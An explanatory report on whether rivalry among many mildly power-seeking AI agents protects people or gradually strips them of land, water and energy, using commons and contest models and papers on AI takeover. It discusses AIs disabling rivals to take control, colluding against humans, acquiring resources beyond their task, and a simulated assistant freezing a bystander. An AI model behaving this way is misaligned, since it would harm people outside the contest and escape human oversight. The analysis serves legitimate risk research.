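# Does competition among many AI agents for finite resources protect humans or squeeze them?

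## What is the disagreement, and what would count as protecting humans?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions, such as writing and running software, trading shares, bidding for electricity or booking a meeting room. Many such agents already operate side by side for different owners. People who study AI risk have long asked what would happen if agents gathered more resources and influence than anyone intended. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) points out that, until recently, most of this discussion assumed a single system that pulls far ahead of all others and takes control. This report instead considers many agents of roughly equal strength, each only mildly power-seeking, meaning that it tends to acquire somewhat more than its task needs without aiming at total control. The question is whether competition among these agents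 protects humans or leaves them with less.

In this report, a contender is an AI agent that competes with other AI agents for a resource. A third party is anyone who holds or needs that resource but takes no part in the competition. Third parties are usually human.

The argument that competition protects humans is that an agent that takes too much threatens all the others, which need the same resources for their own goals. The others could outbid it, expose it, refuse to deal with it or join forces against it. The result would be a balance of power, in which no agent can dominate because the others would combine to stop it. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a book chapter on how civilisation might absorb AI, describes a society of agents that "hold each other in check". It also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who thinks a great many AIs are far more likely to stop the occasional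 bad actor than one AI is to become vastly more powerful than everything else.

The opposing argument starts from who is in the contest. Humans mostly aren't. Rivalry gives each contender a reason to guard its share against the other contenders, and no reason to leave anything for people who cannot hit back. Every contender takes a little, all of them take at once, and what humans have left shrinks as the takings add up. That is the squeeze. Holding back doesn't help either, because a contender that holds back just leaves more for its rivals. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* gives a version of this with ordinary companies: a firm could choose a less dangerous pesticide, but it would cost more, and buyers would move to a seller who uses the cheap one. (AI Impacts also concede that they know of no such dynamic that has ever threatened humanity as a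 whole, and that AI might improve some of them.)

Both arguments can be right at once, because rivalry can limit each contender's share without limiting the total they take from humans. Suppose humans farm every field in a valley of 1,000 hectares, and ten contenders arrive and acquire 70 hectares each. Each contender holds only 7% of the valley, and any nine of them could defeat the tenth if it tried to take more. Humans are still the largest single landholder, with 300 hectares, but they have lost 700.

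### Why contenders would want the same things

The ten contenders in the valley need not resemble each other. The usual reason for expecting them all to seek land anyway is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals find the same means useful. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, lists the standard means: staying in existence, keeping one's goals intact, thinking better, having better technology, and acquiring resources. Even an agent that cared only about calculating digits of π would do better with more hardware. The argument works even if AI has no inner life. It is enough to treat an AI's preferences as a summary of what it reliably does, as *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) does.

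Philosophers dispute how much the instrumental convergence thesis shows. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading defences of the thesis, including theorems, are too weak to support a forecast of catastrophe. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds that the thesis gets something important right but is of limited help in predicting what an agent will do. Mild power-seeking is a weaker assumption than the one Thorstad attacks, but it is still an assumption.

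Convergence hurts anyone only if the thing in demand is finite, so that one user's gain leaves less for the rest. Economists call such goods rival. Land, energy and chips are rival, but a million agents can use the same mathematical proof.

A multipolar world has several powerful AI agents, none of them dominant. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* treats multipolarity as a matter of degree, ranging from one centrally controlled system to a diverse network of AIs, people and hybrids, with a few national projects somewhere in between. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* distinguishes two kinds of world with many AIs: an oligopoly of a few, which game theory can model directly, and a "fully diluted" world of almost countless ones, where the large-population tools of economics and evolution fit better. The distinction probably matters a good deal for the argument that competition protects humans. Three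 powerful AIs can monitor one another, but it is harder to notice a hundred thousand small agents each taking slightly too much, and much harder to organise against them.

### Supplier, holder, bystander

What competition does to a human depends on what that human is to the contenders.

A supplier provides something AIs need, such as labour or the upkeep of a power grid. Competition among AIs helps suppliers, since having several buyers is better than having one. Mohseni agrees that this competition raises the human share, but puts a ceiling on it. The ceiling depends on the AI's independence, the fraction of its output that it could produce without human cooperation. If independence is 0.8, human cooperation accounts for a fifth of the AI's output, and an AI that does not care about humans will give up at most a fifth of the resources to get it, however much AIs compete. If independence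 is 1, such an AI will give up nothing.

Someone may own something AIs want, such as a field, a power station or a stock of metal. The owner may sell it at a high price, but may also lose it in a conflict, or keep it and find that AIs have outbid everyone for the other things the owner has to buy.

A bystander uses the same resources as the competing agents but sells them nothing and has no legal claim to those resources. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated this position in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. On a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes, a user and a bystander each walk toward goals that keep reappearing in new places. An AI assistant learns to help the user, and its training gives no weight to the bystander. The researchers measured the bystander's empowerment, which is roughly how much the bystander's next three actions determine where things end up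 (formally, the mutual information between those actions and the resulting state). They compared this with the bystander's empowerment when the assistant acted at random.

Yang and colleagues ran 100 random layouts for each of four sets of abilities and trained the assistant in two ways. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the combination. Both extremes came from the most capable assistant, which could move any box and freeze the bystander for three turns. It disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts when training rewarded it for working out the user's goal and serving it, and in 27% when training rewarded it for keeping the user's options wide. They suspect that the goal-serving version treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove it. In another layout, the bystander starts in a corner with a box in the way, and the assistant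 leaves the box there because moving it never helps the user.

These are toy worlds with one assistant each, so they don't test rivalry, and the simulated bystander never learns to fight back. But the results suggest that an assistant can harm bystanders without hostility or even attention to them, and that this harm isn't inevitable. When the researchers rewarded the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well as the user's, the bystander gained in 52% of the 106 layouts where an assistant trained only on the user's options had done damage, though the user's score was lower.

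The reassuring argument is implicitly about suppliers. Foresight Institute says that a small player will uphold the common rules because they let it employ everyone else's efforts. That reason extends to humans only while human effort is worth employing. The squeeze argument is implicitly about bystanders, who have nothing to withhold. Holders don't fit neatly into either argument, because having many rival bidders helps someone selling a field but hurts someone renting one. Most people occupy more than one of these positions. A hypothetical electrician who owns a house and drinks from the town reservoir is a supplier, a holder and a bystander, and could gain in one capacity while losing in another.

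### When does an AI's gain become a human loss?

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, argues that the assumption that any power AIs gain must come from somebody confuses two kinds of power. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't, and power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things. If one party has illegitimate power over another, somebody has lost by definition. But one party can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may grow rich and capable while patients gain capacities too. Instrumental convergence is a thesis about power-to, so "humans will become powerless" does not follow from "AIs will become powerful" without further argument.

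Someone who invents a better way to mine may leave everybody with more metal. But when easily acquired resources are limited, one actor can deprive another by acquiring them, even without stealing or wanting to control anyone. Bales adds that using power-to can also do damage by making the world less hospitable for its inhabitants.

Bales distinguishes three ways humans might lose out. *Domination* is being subject to another's illegitimate power. A basketball coach who directs a consenting team for the team's own good has power over the players but does not dominate them. *Incapacitation* is losing the ability to build a good life, with food, shelter and social ties. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

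These losses do not all require the same kind of AI. An AI has a motive to control people only if it is strong enough to do so but still weak enough to want their labour or fear their interference, and Bales is unsure whether this middle range of capability exists. Incapacitation through lost resources does not require an AI in that range, since it can happen to people who pose no threat and have nothing to offer. This makes it the closest of the three to the squeeze.

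Bales argues that mildly power-seeking agents probably wouldn't incapacitate anyone, because agents with modest goals have modest needs. On this view, the serious danger comes from agents whose goals stretch over vast scales and long times. But Bales notes in a footnote that this argument assumes relatively few systems are outside human control. If enough of them each acquired a small quantity of resources, they might together take what humans need, as a plague of locusts strips a landscape that no single locust could harm. Bales makes the same point in other footnotes about many minor uses of power over people and about influence on society.

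Bales also briefly considers the reassuring argument that in a multipolar world humans might ally with some AIs against others, which would make it risky for any one AI to use force. Bales pursues neither argument, saying that multi-agent cases would need a separate paper. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) also mentions that humans might play AIs off against each other, but it doesn't develop the idea and calls such interactions difficult to formalise.

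### What would count as protection

Some of the disagreement is about what people check for. People who trust rivalry to protect humans tend to check that no single AI dominates. Foresight Institute wants civilisation to preserve "robust multipolarity" and to concentrate on avoiding the worst outcomes. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives several decent reasons for wanting this: one dominant system could permanently lock in one set of values, it would be a single point of failure, and the prospect of it might tempt rival powers to strike first. But the absence of a dominant AI is a weak test of whether humans are safe, because the valley passes it, and because many AIs could collectively dominate humans in Bales's sense even if none of them dominated the others.

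A more demanding test asks whether humans are at least as well off as they were before AI. Mohseni calls this level the pre-AI baseline and gives it a simple formula. Let *x* be the share of all resources that humans hold and *s* the productivity of those resources in human hands. Human well-being is then

u(x) = 1 − e^(−sx).

Before AI, humans hold everything (*x* = 1) and productivity is 1, so the baseline is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. Setting the outcome with AI equal to this baseline shows that humans need a share of 1/*s* to stay level. If AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, a quarter of them is enough. The farmers in the valley, down to 30% of their land, break even if each hectare yields about 3.3 times what it used to. If it yields less, they are worse off than before the contenders came, even if no contender misbehaves.

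The baseline differs from the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if bargaining fails. Humans can lose land, energy and materials when talks break down, so their disagreement point can be well below the baseline, and in Mohseni's model bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point. Suppose a breakdown would leave humans with 60% of their pre-AI well-being. They would rationally accept a deal that leaves them with 70%, even though they would be worse off than if AI had never existed. Human consent to an arrangement is therefore poor evidence that it protects humans.

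Mohseni claims only that the baseline is the one implied by the hope that humans and AIs will both gain from each other, not that it is the right moral standard. A world in which humans live as comfortably as before on a quarter of the resources might well fail a standard of fair division. The answer also depends on which humans are considered, since a small group that controls something AIs need can stay above the baseline long after everyone else has dropped below it.

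The remaining test is whether humans keep their influence over society. Bales calls losing it disenfranchisement. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, in an abstract quoted in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, argue that humans could lose this influence without any coordinated power-seeking, as machines become more competitive than people in almost every social function. Bales imagines humans who flourish on Earth and keep most of its resources while AIs build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy, in which humans have no say. Those humans could easily be above the pre-AI baseline, and Bales leaves it somewhat open whether to call them disempowered. The case for caring about influence on Earth is more practical. People who have lost their say over the rules may still be above the baseline, but they have no obvious way to stop a squeeze if one begins.

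## How is rivalry supposed to hold each AI agent in check?

Foresight Institute credits the first influential version of the idea that AIs could police one another to *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 2015 the idea became part of the case for founding OpenAI. Fortune (2015) reported that the founders, including Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman, meant to improve humanity's odds by funding research for non-commercial use. Musk wanted AI to be "widespread", and in an interview excerpted in Afflictor's *We Want AI To Be Widespread*, he described the choice as one between many AIs and a small number. Around the same launch, Sam Altman said that many AIs could stop the occasional bad actor. Elektor quotes the comparison behind his remark, which is that people are safe from a character like the film villain Dr. Evil because most people are good and together can contain the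 few who aren't.

Altman's comparison works only if most AIs are good. Several later advocates rely on a much weaker assumption. In *Gaming the Future*, the book that contains *Welcome New Players*, Duettmann, Peterson and Miller take the US Constitution as their model. Its designers did not count on officials being good, so they gave each one as little power as the job allowed and set the institutions against one another. They accepted a slower government in exchange for a safer one. On this view, nobody needs to know an AI's ultimate goals as long as it can achieve them only through dealings that the others accept.

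Brin (2026), a writer and futurist, says that reciprocal competition, of the kind that lawyers, businesses and scientists engage in, is the only method that has ever tamed human predators. That is a large claim, and the examples make it look a little stronger than it is, because they include courts and markets that lasted but leave out those in which a single party took over. Courts and markets also have human judges and customers, which a contest among AIs need not have.

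### Any two against the third

The core of the argument is that an agent's rivals can together outweigh it. In an invented example, three agents hold 40, 35 and 25 units of computing power, and strength is proportional to holdings. The largest would face 60 units if it tried to dominate, the middle one 65 and the smallest 75. Any bid for dominance therefore fails if the other two combine, and an agent that can work this out won't try.

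The sizes matter less than one might expect. With holdings of 49, 49 and 2, any two still outweigh the third, and the contender with 2 units decides which of the giants wins. (Hence the hope that humans, though weak, could be the deciding ally.)

In general, if the contenders together hold *T* and one of them holds *a*, the others can stop it as long as

a < T − a,

which means as long as it holds less than half of what the contenders hold between them. This is a condition on proportions. Multiply every holding by the same number and it is satisfied exactly as before.

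If the example also includes humans and there are 200 units in all, humans start with the other 100. Each contender then expands by 80%, entirely at human expense, to 72, 63 and 45. The largest now faces rivals with a combined 108 units, the same ratio as before, so it is still as safely contained. But the three together hold 180 units, and humans are down to 20. No contender gained on another along the way, so none had a reason to raise the alarm.

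Balancing among AI agents can even add to humans' losses. If one of three agents takes ten more units from humans, the other two could fight it, or they could restore the old proportions by each taking more from humans too. Fighting usually uses up more of their resources.

### Combining in time

Even the cap on each contender's share depends on the others combining against anyone who tries to exceed it. They have to notice the attempt, agree on who is making it, and trust one another enough to act. They also have to resist the temptation to leave the fighting to someone else. That temptation is weak with three contenders, because the leader wins if either of the others stands aside, but strong with a hundred.

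They also need time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, have studied what they call the polarity problem: if power-seeking AIs of great general ability come to exist, will one of them end up in control, or will several survive? Their simplest model has two such AIs, one of which appears before the other. The leader prepares an attack that would permanently disable its rival, and the rival prepares a defence. Let *A* be the time an attack takes to prepare, *D* the time a defence takes, and *L* the lag between the leader and the rival. The leader ends up alone if

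A < L + D.

The model assumes that both AIs take the same time to become able to act, so this time cancels out.

Suppose an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 3 days and the lag is 15 days. The rival is safe on day 18, with 12 days to spare. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein vary each number slightly around its average, the chance of a single survivor is about 0.3%. With a lag of 60 days and an attack time of 6 days, a single survivor is nearly certain. If either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time, the rival cannot defend itself in time.

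Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a provisional case that both are probably longer, which is bad for the balance of power. Part of the reason comes from computer security. If attacker and defender can each afford to find only one flaw in the defender's software, the defender is safe only when both find the same one. Defence does better when there is enough money to find nearly all the flaws. Lags might shrink as more projects compete, since there would be fewer gaps between one level of ability and the next, but sudden jumps in capability would lengthen them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that having more projects also makes it harder for humans to find and disable the dangerous ones, or to agree not to build them.

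### Making attacks too expensive

In the simple model, the leader attacks automatically. A more sensible leader would first consider what happens if the attack fails. The victim might retaliate or cut off trade, and if those penalties are large, even a leader with good odds of winning may prefer peace. This is deterrence, which, unlike a coalition, nobody has to organise in advance.

Whether the leader attacks depends heavily on the penalty for failure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that victory is worth 100 to the leader and peace is worth 60. If a failed attack is worth 0, the leader attacks only when its chance of winning is above 60%. If a failed attack is worth 55, a chance just over 11% is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that without a substantial penalty for failure, we should almost always expect the leader to attack.

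They find that two things make attacks less attractive. The first is uncertainty about who is ahead. An AI that might be behind has to guard against another striking first, so it puts its effort into defence. The second is the number of rivals. An attacker must defeat every rival to end up alone, and it has to divide its resources among the attacks. If the outcomes are independent, an attacker with a 90% chance of beating each rival has an 81% chance of beating two and a 35% chance of beating ten, before allowing for the thinner spread of resources.

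In May 2025, Drexler similarly argued in *AI Prospects* that radical uncertainty about what AI will be able to do gives rival states more reason to seek security through "cooperative stability" than to bet on winning an arms race.

This is in some tension with the case for coalitions, because a coalition against the leader forms more easily when everyone can see who the leader is, while deterrence in this model works better when nobody is sure. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that political scientists usually expect good information to prevent wars by helping the parties strike a bargain. They say their result differs because their AIs can't bargain, and they defend that assumption by arguing that a leader could take a concession today and attack tomorrow anyway. They also grant that if there is a lot to gain from trade, the leader might keep its word, and then more powers would survive.

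A bigger limitation is that the model counts only attempts to disable a rival for good as attacks. A mildly power-seeking contender has no such plan, so nothing deters it. If it buys up a farmer's water rights, it injures no other contender, so none has a reason to punish it. Some of the defences would still help humans directly. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that software that automatically finds and repairs security flaws would protect people as well as AIs.

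### Informing on one another

Rivals can also hurt one another by exposing faults, and Brin (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, wants AIs to be rewarded for doing so. Brin wants the most powerful AIs to have separate identities, since the parts of one corporate system or one spreading mass of software cannot be rivals. To keep competition fair, Brin would let AIs that grow large while behaving well reproduce by splitting into smaller ones. Brin agrees with a reader that such a contest needs rules and referees, and expects some AIs to cheat anyway.

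*Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that a single organisation in charge of AI would typically put less effort into red-teaming (attacking one's own systems to find their weaknesses) than a whole field of competitors would. This would give a deceptive AI a better chance of getting past the tests.

Informing has one clear advantage over coalitions, which is that a single honest rival may be enough. Drexler (2025), in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, builds a whole design on this. Some AI systems propose plans and others look for faults in them. Humans choose, with advice from competing systems, and specialised agents carry out the pieces under the eye of further systems that report back. None of these systems has to be trustworthy alone. What has to fail is collusion, meaning cooperation among supposed rivals at the expense of someone outside the agreement, and Drexler lists what makes it fail:

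- many participants, so that a conspiracy must be large;
- a task in which one defector is enough to spoil the conspiracy;
- different histories and opposed objectives;
- narrow, controlled channels of communication;
- one-off decisions that others can't easily observe;
- no shared knowledge of the wider situation.

Drexler thinks these conditions are practical and that good engineering often favours them anyway. For instance, diverse critics catch more errors, and a system that answers each question afresh gives more stable results.

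But Drexler's plan is for AI systems that somebody has arranged, with humans at the centre. Independent competitors in a market talk to whomever they like and meet the same rivals repeatedly. AIs that can't communicate, don't see one another's actions and know little about the overall situation will have trouble conspiring against humans, but they will have just as much trouble combining against an AI that is getting too strong. That may be acceptable in Drexler's design, because the critics report to humans, who can act. Without humans in that position, it isn't clear who would respond to a report.

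An informer exposes whatever earns a reward. Fraud and sabotage would presumably qualify, but legally acquiring slightly too many resources would qualify only if someone had written a rule against it and could measure it. Brin suggests rewarding informers with computer memory, processing power or access to real-world resources. These are finite, so each reward leaves a little less for everyone else, including humans.

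### Rallying around human interests

The versions of the argument so far don't require any AI to care about humans. Another version assumes that some of them care a little. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues against the idea that humans could play hostile AIs off against one another. In the comments, a reader objects that the post attacks the wrong version of this idea. The reader argues that AIs that partly share human values have a natural bond that selfish AIs lack, because human interests are the obvious thing for them to agree on, even without negotiation. They would therefore form a coalition, and the other AIs would have to form one against it. The reader compares this to the Second World War, in which the democracies had their citizens' interests in common, while Germany and Japan had little in common beyond their enemies. The post's author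 concedes that the argument it attacked was not the strongest of its kind.

The precedent is less clear-cut than the reader suggests. The Soviet Union fought on the winning side and, as the reader says, fell out with its partners as soon as the war ended, so shared concern for citizens can't have been the only thing holding that coalition together.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have a related reason for preferring many powers to one. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If a single AI takes over, there is a 90% chance that it doesn't share them. If a large population survives, about a tenth of it will. They think the large population is safer for humans, provided the AIs don't spend their time at war, since humans could become civilian casualties. But if power is evenly spread, the friendly AIs have only 10% of it, and they can protect humans only if AIs holding much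 of the other 90% have their own reasons to cooperate.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told TIME in early 2024 that if someone builds a dangerous AI, "it's my good AI against your bad AI", and that smarter, good AIs will take down the bad ones as police and armies do. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if powerful AI were free for all to use. LeCun answered that many Americans own powerful weapons too, but that doesn't support his analogy.

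LeCun's argument relies on the good side keeping a lead, not on a balance of power. He favours open release because it speeds progress and so, in his view, keeps bad actors behind. He also doesn't expect AIs to seek power of their own accord, since people will set their goals. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he worries most that a few companies with proprietary systems will control what everybody reads. Wide distribution is a reasonable answer to that danger, but it was never meant to address a very large number of obedient AIs, each getting slightly more than its share for its owner.

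Whether AIs would join together to defend human interests also depends on which interests are threatened. An AI could firmly oppose killing people but have no view about who should own farmland. It would join a coalition against a murderous rival and continue buying farmland afterward.

### When one contender grows faster

A balance that holds today can fail in three years even if everyone follows the rules. In the earlier example of 40, 35 and 25 units, this would happen if the largest contender grew by 30% a year while the other two grew by 10%.

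| | Largest contender | Other two together | Left for humans (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| After 1 year | 52 | 66 | 82 |
| After 2 years | 68 | 73 | 60 |
| After 3 years | 88 | 80 | 32 |

The balance fails during the third year. The other two agents need to act before then, when the leader has done nothing except grow. Humans have lost 40% of their holdings by the end of the second year, while the balance is still intact.

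Waiting is dangerous for the two laggards, so they may strike early. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists continual takeover attempts, and the instability they bring, among the risks of a world with many AIs. *Gaming the Future* acknowledges that the expectation of voluntary dealing can collapse once one entity is so large that the rest of the world isn't much bigger. It expresses the hope that a world of specialists will give nobody much reason to build such an entity. That hope is reasonable if specialists do outperform generalists, but specialization offers little protection if one contender finds a better way to improve itself.

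Unequal ability can do the same damage without any growth. Holdings measure strength only if everyone uses them equally well. If the largest contender gets 60% more out of each unit than its rivals, its 40 units are worth 64 of theirs, and it outweighs the other two combined.

### When the contenders are copies

Software is easy to copy, so a count of agents can badly overstate the number of independent powers. Suppose the contenders with 35 and 25 units run the same model and act together whenever it matters. Then they hold 60 units against the third contender's 40, and the balance is gone. Brin's remedy for size is to split a large AI into smaller ones, but these share an origin, and if they still act together, the split changes nothing. Brin does foresee that an AI might try to flood the world with its offspring.

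Having many AIs also loses two of its advantages if they are copies of one another. If ten independent AIs each have a 10% chance of sharing human values, there is a 65% chance that at least one does. For ten copies of one AI, the chance is 10%, because either all of them share those values or none does. Copies are also weaker at defence. The attacker had a 35% chance of beating ten independent rivals, but that goes back up to roughly 90% if all ten have the same security flaw, because the method that works on one works on the rest.

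Copies of a model don't always act as one. Two instances that bid on behalf of different farmers for the same field are rivals, and Drexler's conditions suggest keeping them rivals by giving them opposed tasks and different information and by restricting what they can tell each other. But separate tasks don't remove habits that the copies share. If a model tends to acquire somewhat more than it needs, every instance probably will, whoever it works for, and an instance that reviews another's purchases may well consider them normal.

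## Why might someone who does not compete lose to every contender at once?

Economists and ecologists studied this problem in fisheries and pastures long before anyone applied it to AI. Hardin (1968), in *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*, describes a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps everything it earns, which Hardin counts as nearly +1. The animal also wears down the grass, but all the herdsmen share that loss, so its owner bears only a fraction of −1. Every herdsman therefore gains by adding one animal after another.

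Hardin took the scenario from an 1833 pamphlet. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) note that credit for the modern theory usually goes to two economists Hardin doesn't mention, Gordon and Scott. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) argued that overfishing happens because the sea yields no economic rent, which is what a resource earns beyond the cost of working it. Fishing grounds were under open access, meaning that any boat could fish them and none controlled them, so boats kept arriving until there was nothing left to gain by sending another.

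Hardin's herdsmen ruin themselves. The squeeze also involves a person who needs the pasture but owns no cattle, and who shares the damage but gets none of the earnings.

### Each takes less and all take more

Gilles, Mallozzi and Messalli (2021), in *Emergent Collaboration in Social Purpose Games*, analyse a simple version of the commons as a game. A resource has size 1, and *n* contenders draw on it. Each takes an amount *x*, together they take *X*, and each earns

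x(1 − X).

The factor 1 − *X* is there because the users also care how much remains for later. With groundwater, for example, the more everybody pumps, the deeper the wells have to go.

Suppose a contender's rivals take *Y* between them. The contender then earns *x*(1 − *Y* − *x*). Taking slightly more brings in 1 − *Y* − *x* per unit, but it also lowers the value of the *x* units the contender already has, so the net gain per unit is 1 − *Y* − 2*x*. The contender stops when this reaches zero, which is when it has taken half of what its rivals leave. If all contenders are alike, *Y* is (*n* − 1)*x*, and each takes

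x = 1/(n + 1).

Together, the *n* contenders take *n*/(*n* + 1) of the resource, which leaves 1/(*n* + 1) for the third party. The third party gets the same share as one contender, even if that party is all of humanity.

| Contenders | Each takes | All take | Remains for humans | Contenders' combined earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 33% | 67% | 33% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 20% | 80% | 20% | 0.16 |
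| 9 | 10% | 90% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 99 | 1% | 99% | 1% | 0.01 |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the largest share falls from a half to a hundredth, as people who trust competition would hope. But what humans keep falls just as far, even though nobody in the game has lied, colluded or attacked anyone.

By Mohseni's formula, humans facing nine contenders would stay at the pre-AI baseline only if each unit of resources produced ten times as much for them as before. Each additional contender raises the required multiple by one.

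As with Gordon's boats, the number of contenders probably won't stay fixed either. Suppose, for example, that running an agent costs 0.01, in the same units as its earnings. Agents keep joining as long as each can earn that much, so nine join and humans keep 10%. If the cost falls to 0.0001, 99 agents join and humans keep 1%.

### Would humans be better off if the contenders cooperated?

In this game, humans keep more when the contenders cooperate than when they compete. If the contenders take a total share *X* of the resource, their combined earnings are *X*(1 − *X*), which is largest when they take half, however many of them there are. *Steering Noncooperative Games Through Conjecture Design* (2025) works out the case of two contenders, who take a third each if they compete, leaving a third, and a quarter each if they cooperate, leaving half. Nine cooperating contenders would leave humans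 five times as much as nine competing ones.

The same source shows that two players can reach the cooperative result without an agreement if each assumes the other will take as much as it does. Copies of one AI model might well reason this way and be right. So contenders that are copies of one another are poor at checking each other's power, but in this game they could leave more for humans.

All this depends on the contenders wanting some of the resource to remain. They leave half of it in place because it is useful to them there, and humans benefit by accident. A contender that valued only what it held would take everything even if alone, and a group of such contenders would gain nothing by holding back to preserve the stock. The game fits groundwater better than land, because a field's value to its owner need not depend on who owns the next one.

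Cooperation is also hard to keep up. Gilles and colleagues consider eight users, some of whom form a coalition that chooses its total first, while the others respond selfishly. A coalition of five is stable because each member earns 1/80 and would drop to 1/100 by leaving, while each outsider earns 1/64 and would drop to 1/72 by joining. The coalition takes half the resource and the three outsiders take an eighth each, so an eighth remains, compared with a ninth if there were no coalition. That is a gain of less than one and a half percentage points for a bystander, though Gilles and colleagues present partial cooperation as a significant improvement, and it may be one for the users. A coalition of four would be worse for the bystander than none, since it would still take half and leave more outsiders to compete for the rest.

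Contenders would leave more of the resource if they cared about each other. If each of nine contenders added the group's total earnings to its own when deciding how much to take, they would leave about 36% instead of 10%. But *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) proves that no amount of sharing in the group's total earnings will bring the players all the way to the best total. Humans would again gain only as a side effect, since the contenders would be caring about each other.

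### Why the analogy with markets misleads

Competition between contenders can hurt people who aren't competing, even though competition between companies usually helps their customers. *Stochastic Dynamics in Game Theory* explains that the commons game has the same mathematics as Cournot competition, a standard model in which firms choose how much of a product to make and the price falls as the total rises. When there are more firms, each sells less but together they sell more.

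Rivalry increases the total, *X*, whether bakers are competing to sell bread or contenders are competing for a reservoir. Customers benefit when *X* is the amount of bread, because they eat it. When *X* is the amount of water the contenders have removed, a larger *X* leaves less for people who rely on the reservoir. Someone who buys cheap AI services while AI data centres drain the local reservoir both benefits and loses from the rivalry.

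### Two kinds of mildness

So far, the contenders in the game have been limited only by their own interest. Mildly power-seeking agents ought to take less, but how much that helps depends on what makes them stop.

One kind of mild agent stops when another unit is no longer worth the trouble. Suppose each unit costs *c* to acquire, so that a contender earns *x*(1 − *X* − *c*). Each then takes

x = (1 − c)/(n + 1),

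and (1 + *nc*)/(*n* + 1) remains, which is always more than *c*. If *c* is 0.6, a single agent leaves 80% of the resource, nine leave 64%, and a million leave just over 60%. The same result follows if taking is free but each contender cares about humans enough to count every unit they keep as worth *c* to itself. A little concern for humans, if every contender has it, sets a floor under what they lose.

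Another kind of mild agent takes a small fraction of whatever it finds. If each agent takes 1%, the share left after *n* agents is 0.99ⁿ. Ten agents leave 90%, a hundred leave 37% and five hundred leave less than 1%. In the valley of 1,000 hectares, the first agent would take 10 hectares. The five-hundredth, taking the same 1%, would take about 660 square metres from farmers who had under 7 hectares left.

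Someone who tested these agents one at a time would probably prefer the wrong kind. Alone, the agent with the stopping point takes 20% of the resource, and the other takes 1%. But in groups of fifty or more, the 1% takers do more damage. The stopping point works because it depends on the state of the resource, which every agent's taking affects. The 1% rule also depends on the resource, but it only reduces how much each agent takes and never stops it from taking more.

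A stopping point protects less if *c* falls. If better machinery cuts the cost of acquiring a unit from 0.6 to 0.1, nine agents leave 19% instead of 64%. Competition can also weaken restraint that doesn't depend on machinery. AI Impacts gives the example of companies that can afford to treat their workers well because customers don't compare prices very closely. If AI tools make comparison easy, having the lowest price matters more, and the workers lose that protection for a small gain to the customer.

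The floor also holds only if every agent has it. Suppose nine agents with a stopping point of 0.6 share the resource with one that has none. The unrestrained agent takes half. The nine find the resource already below their stopping point and take nothing, so humans keep 50%. With two unrestrained agents, humans keep a third. The restraint of the nine does help, because they would otherwise have taken some too, but the unrestrained agents determine how much is left.

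### What the rivalry itself uses up

Contenders may also spend resources on beating one another. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, surveys models in which contenders put effort into winning a prize, such as a piece of land, a law or a contract. In the best-known version, due to the economist Gordon Tullock, a contender's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. A contender that spends *g* out of a total *G*, for a prize worth *V*, expects to gain

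(g/G)V − g.

When *n* identical contenders each choose *g* as well as they can, each spends (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*², for a total of (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize. As before, adding contenders reduces what each one spends but raises the total. For a prize of 100, two contenders spend 25 each, or 50 in all. Ten contenders spend 9 each, or 90 in all, and each can expect a net gain of 1.

Whether this waste hurts a bystander depends on whose resources the contenders use. Suppose ten AI agents compete for 100 units of a town's electricity by running ever larger computations to outwit one another. If they use 90 units from their own reserves, they have less left for the next acquisition, and the town may be a little safer. If they draw the 90 units from the town's grid, the town loses 190 units in total. A single agent with no rivals would have taken the 100 units and used almost no electricity to get them.

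Some contests produce something useful along the way. Corchón points out that a planner who cared about social welfare would stop many contests, such as fights over monopoly rights, but might subsidise others, such as research competitions. If ten agents compete for a contract by developing better batteries, the losing entries may be valuable too.

### Why undefended holdings go first

Corchón's proof that a contest has a stable outcome includes a step that matters to bystanders. It can't be stable for everyone to make no effort, because anyone could then win the whole prize with a tiny effort.

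An undefended holding can be a better target for every contender than one a rival will fight for. Suppose a contender can go after either of two sites worth 100 each. A rival holds one and will fight for it on equal terms, so each side spends 25, the attacker wins half the time, and its expected gain is 25. A human who cannot fight back holds the other, and taking it brings in nearly 100. As long as there are enough undefended sites to go round, contenders have little reason to attack each other. The threat of retaliation also helps keep them from attacking each other, which makes the undefended sites even more attractive.

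When undefended sites run short, several contenders will want the same one and use up most of its value fighting over it. The fighting hurts the contenders, but it doesn't return the site to the human.

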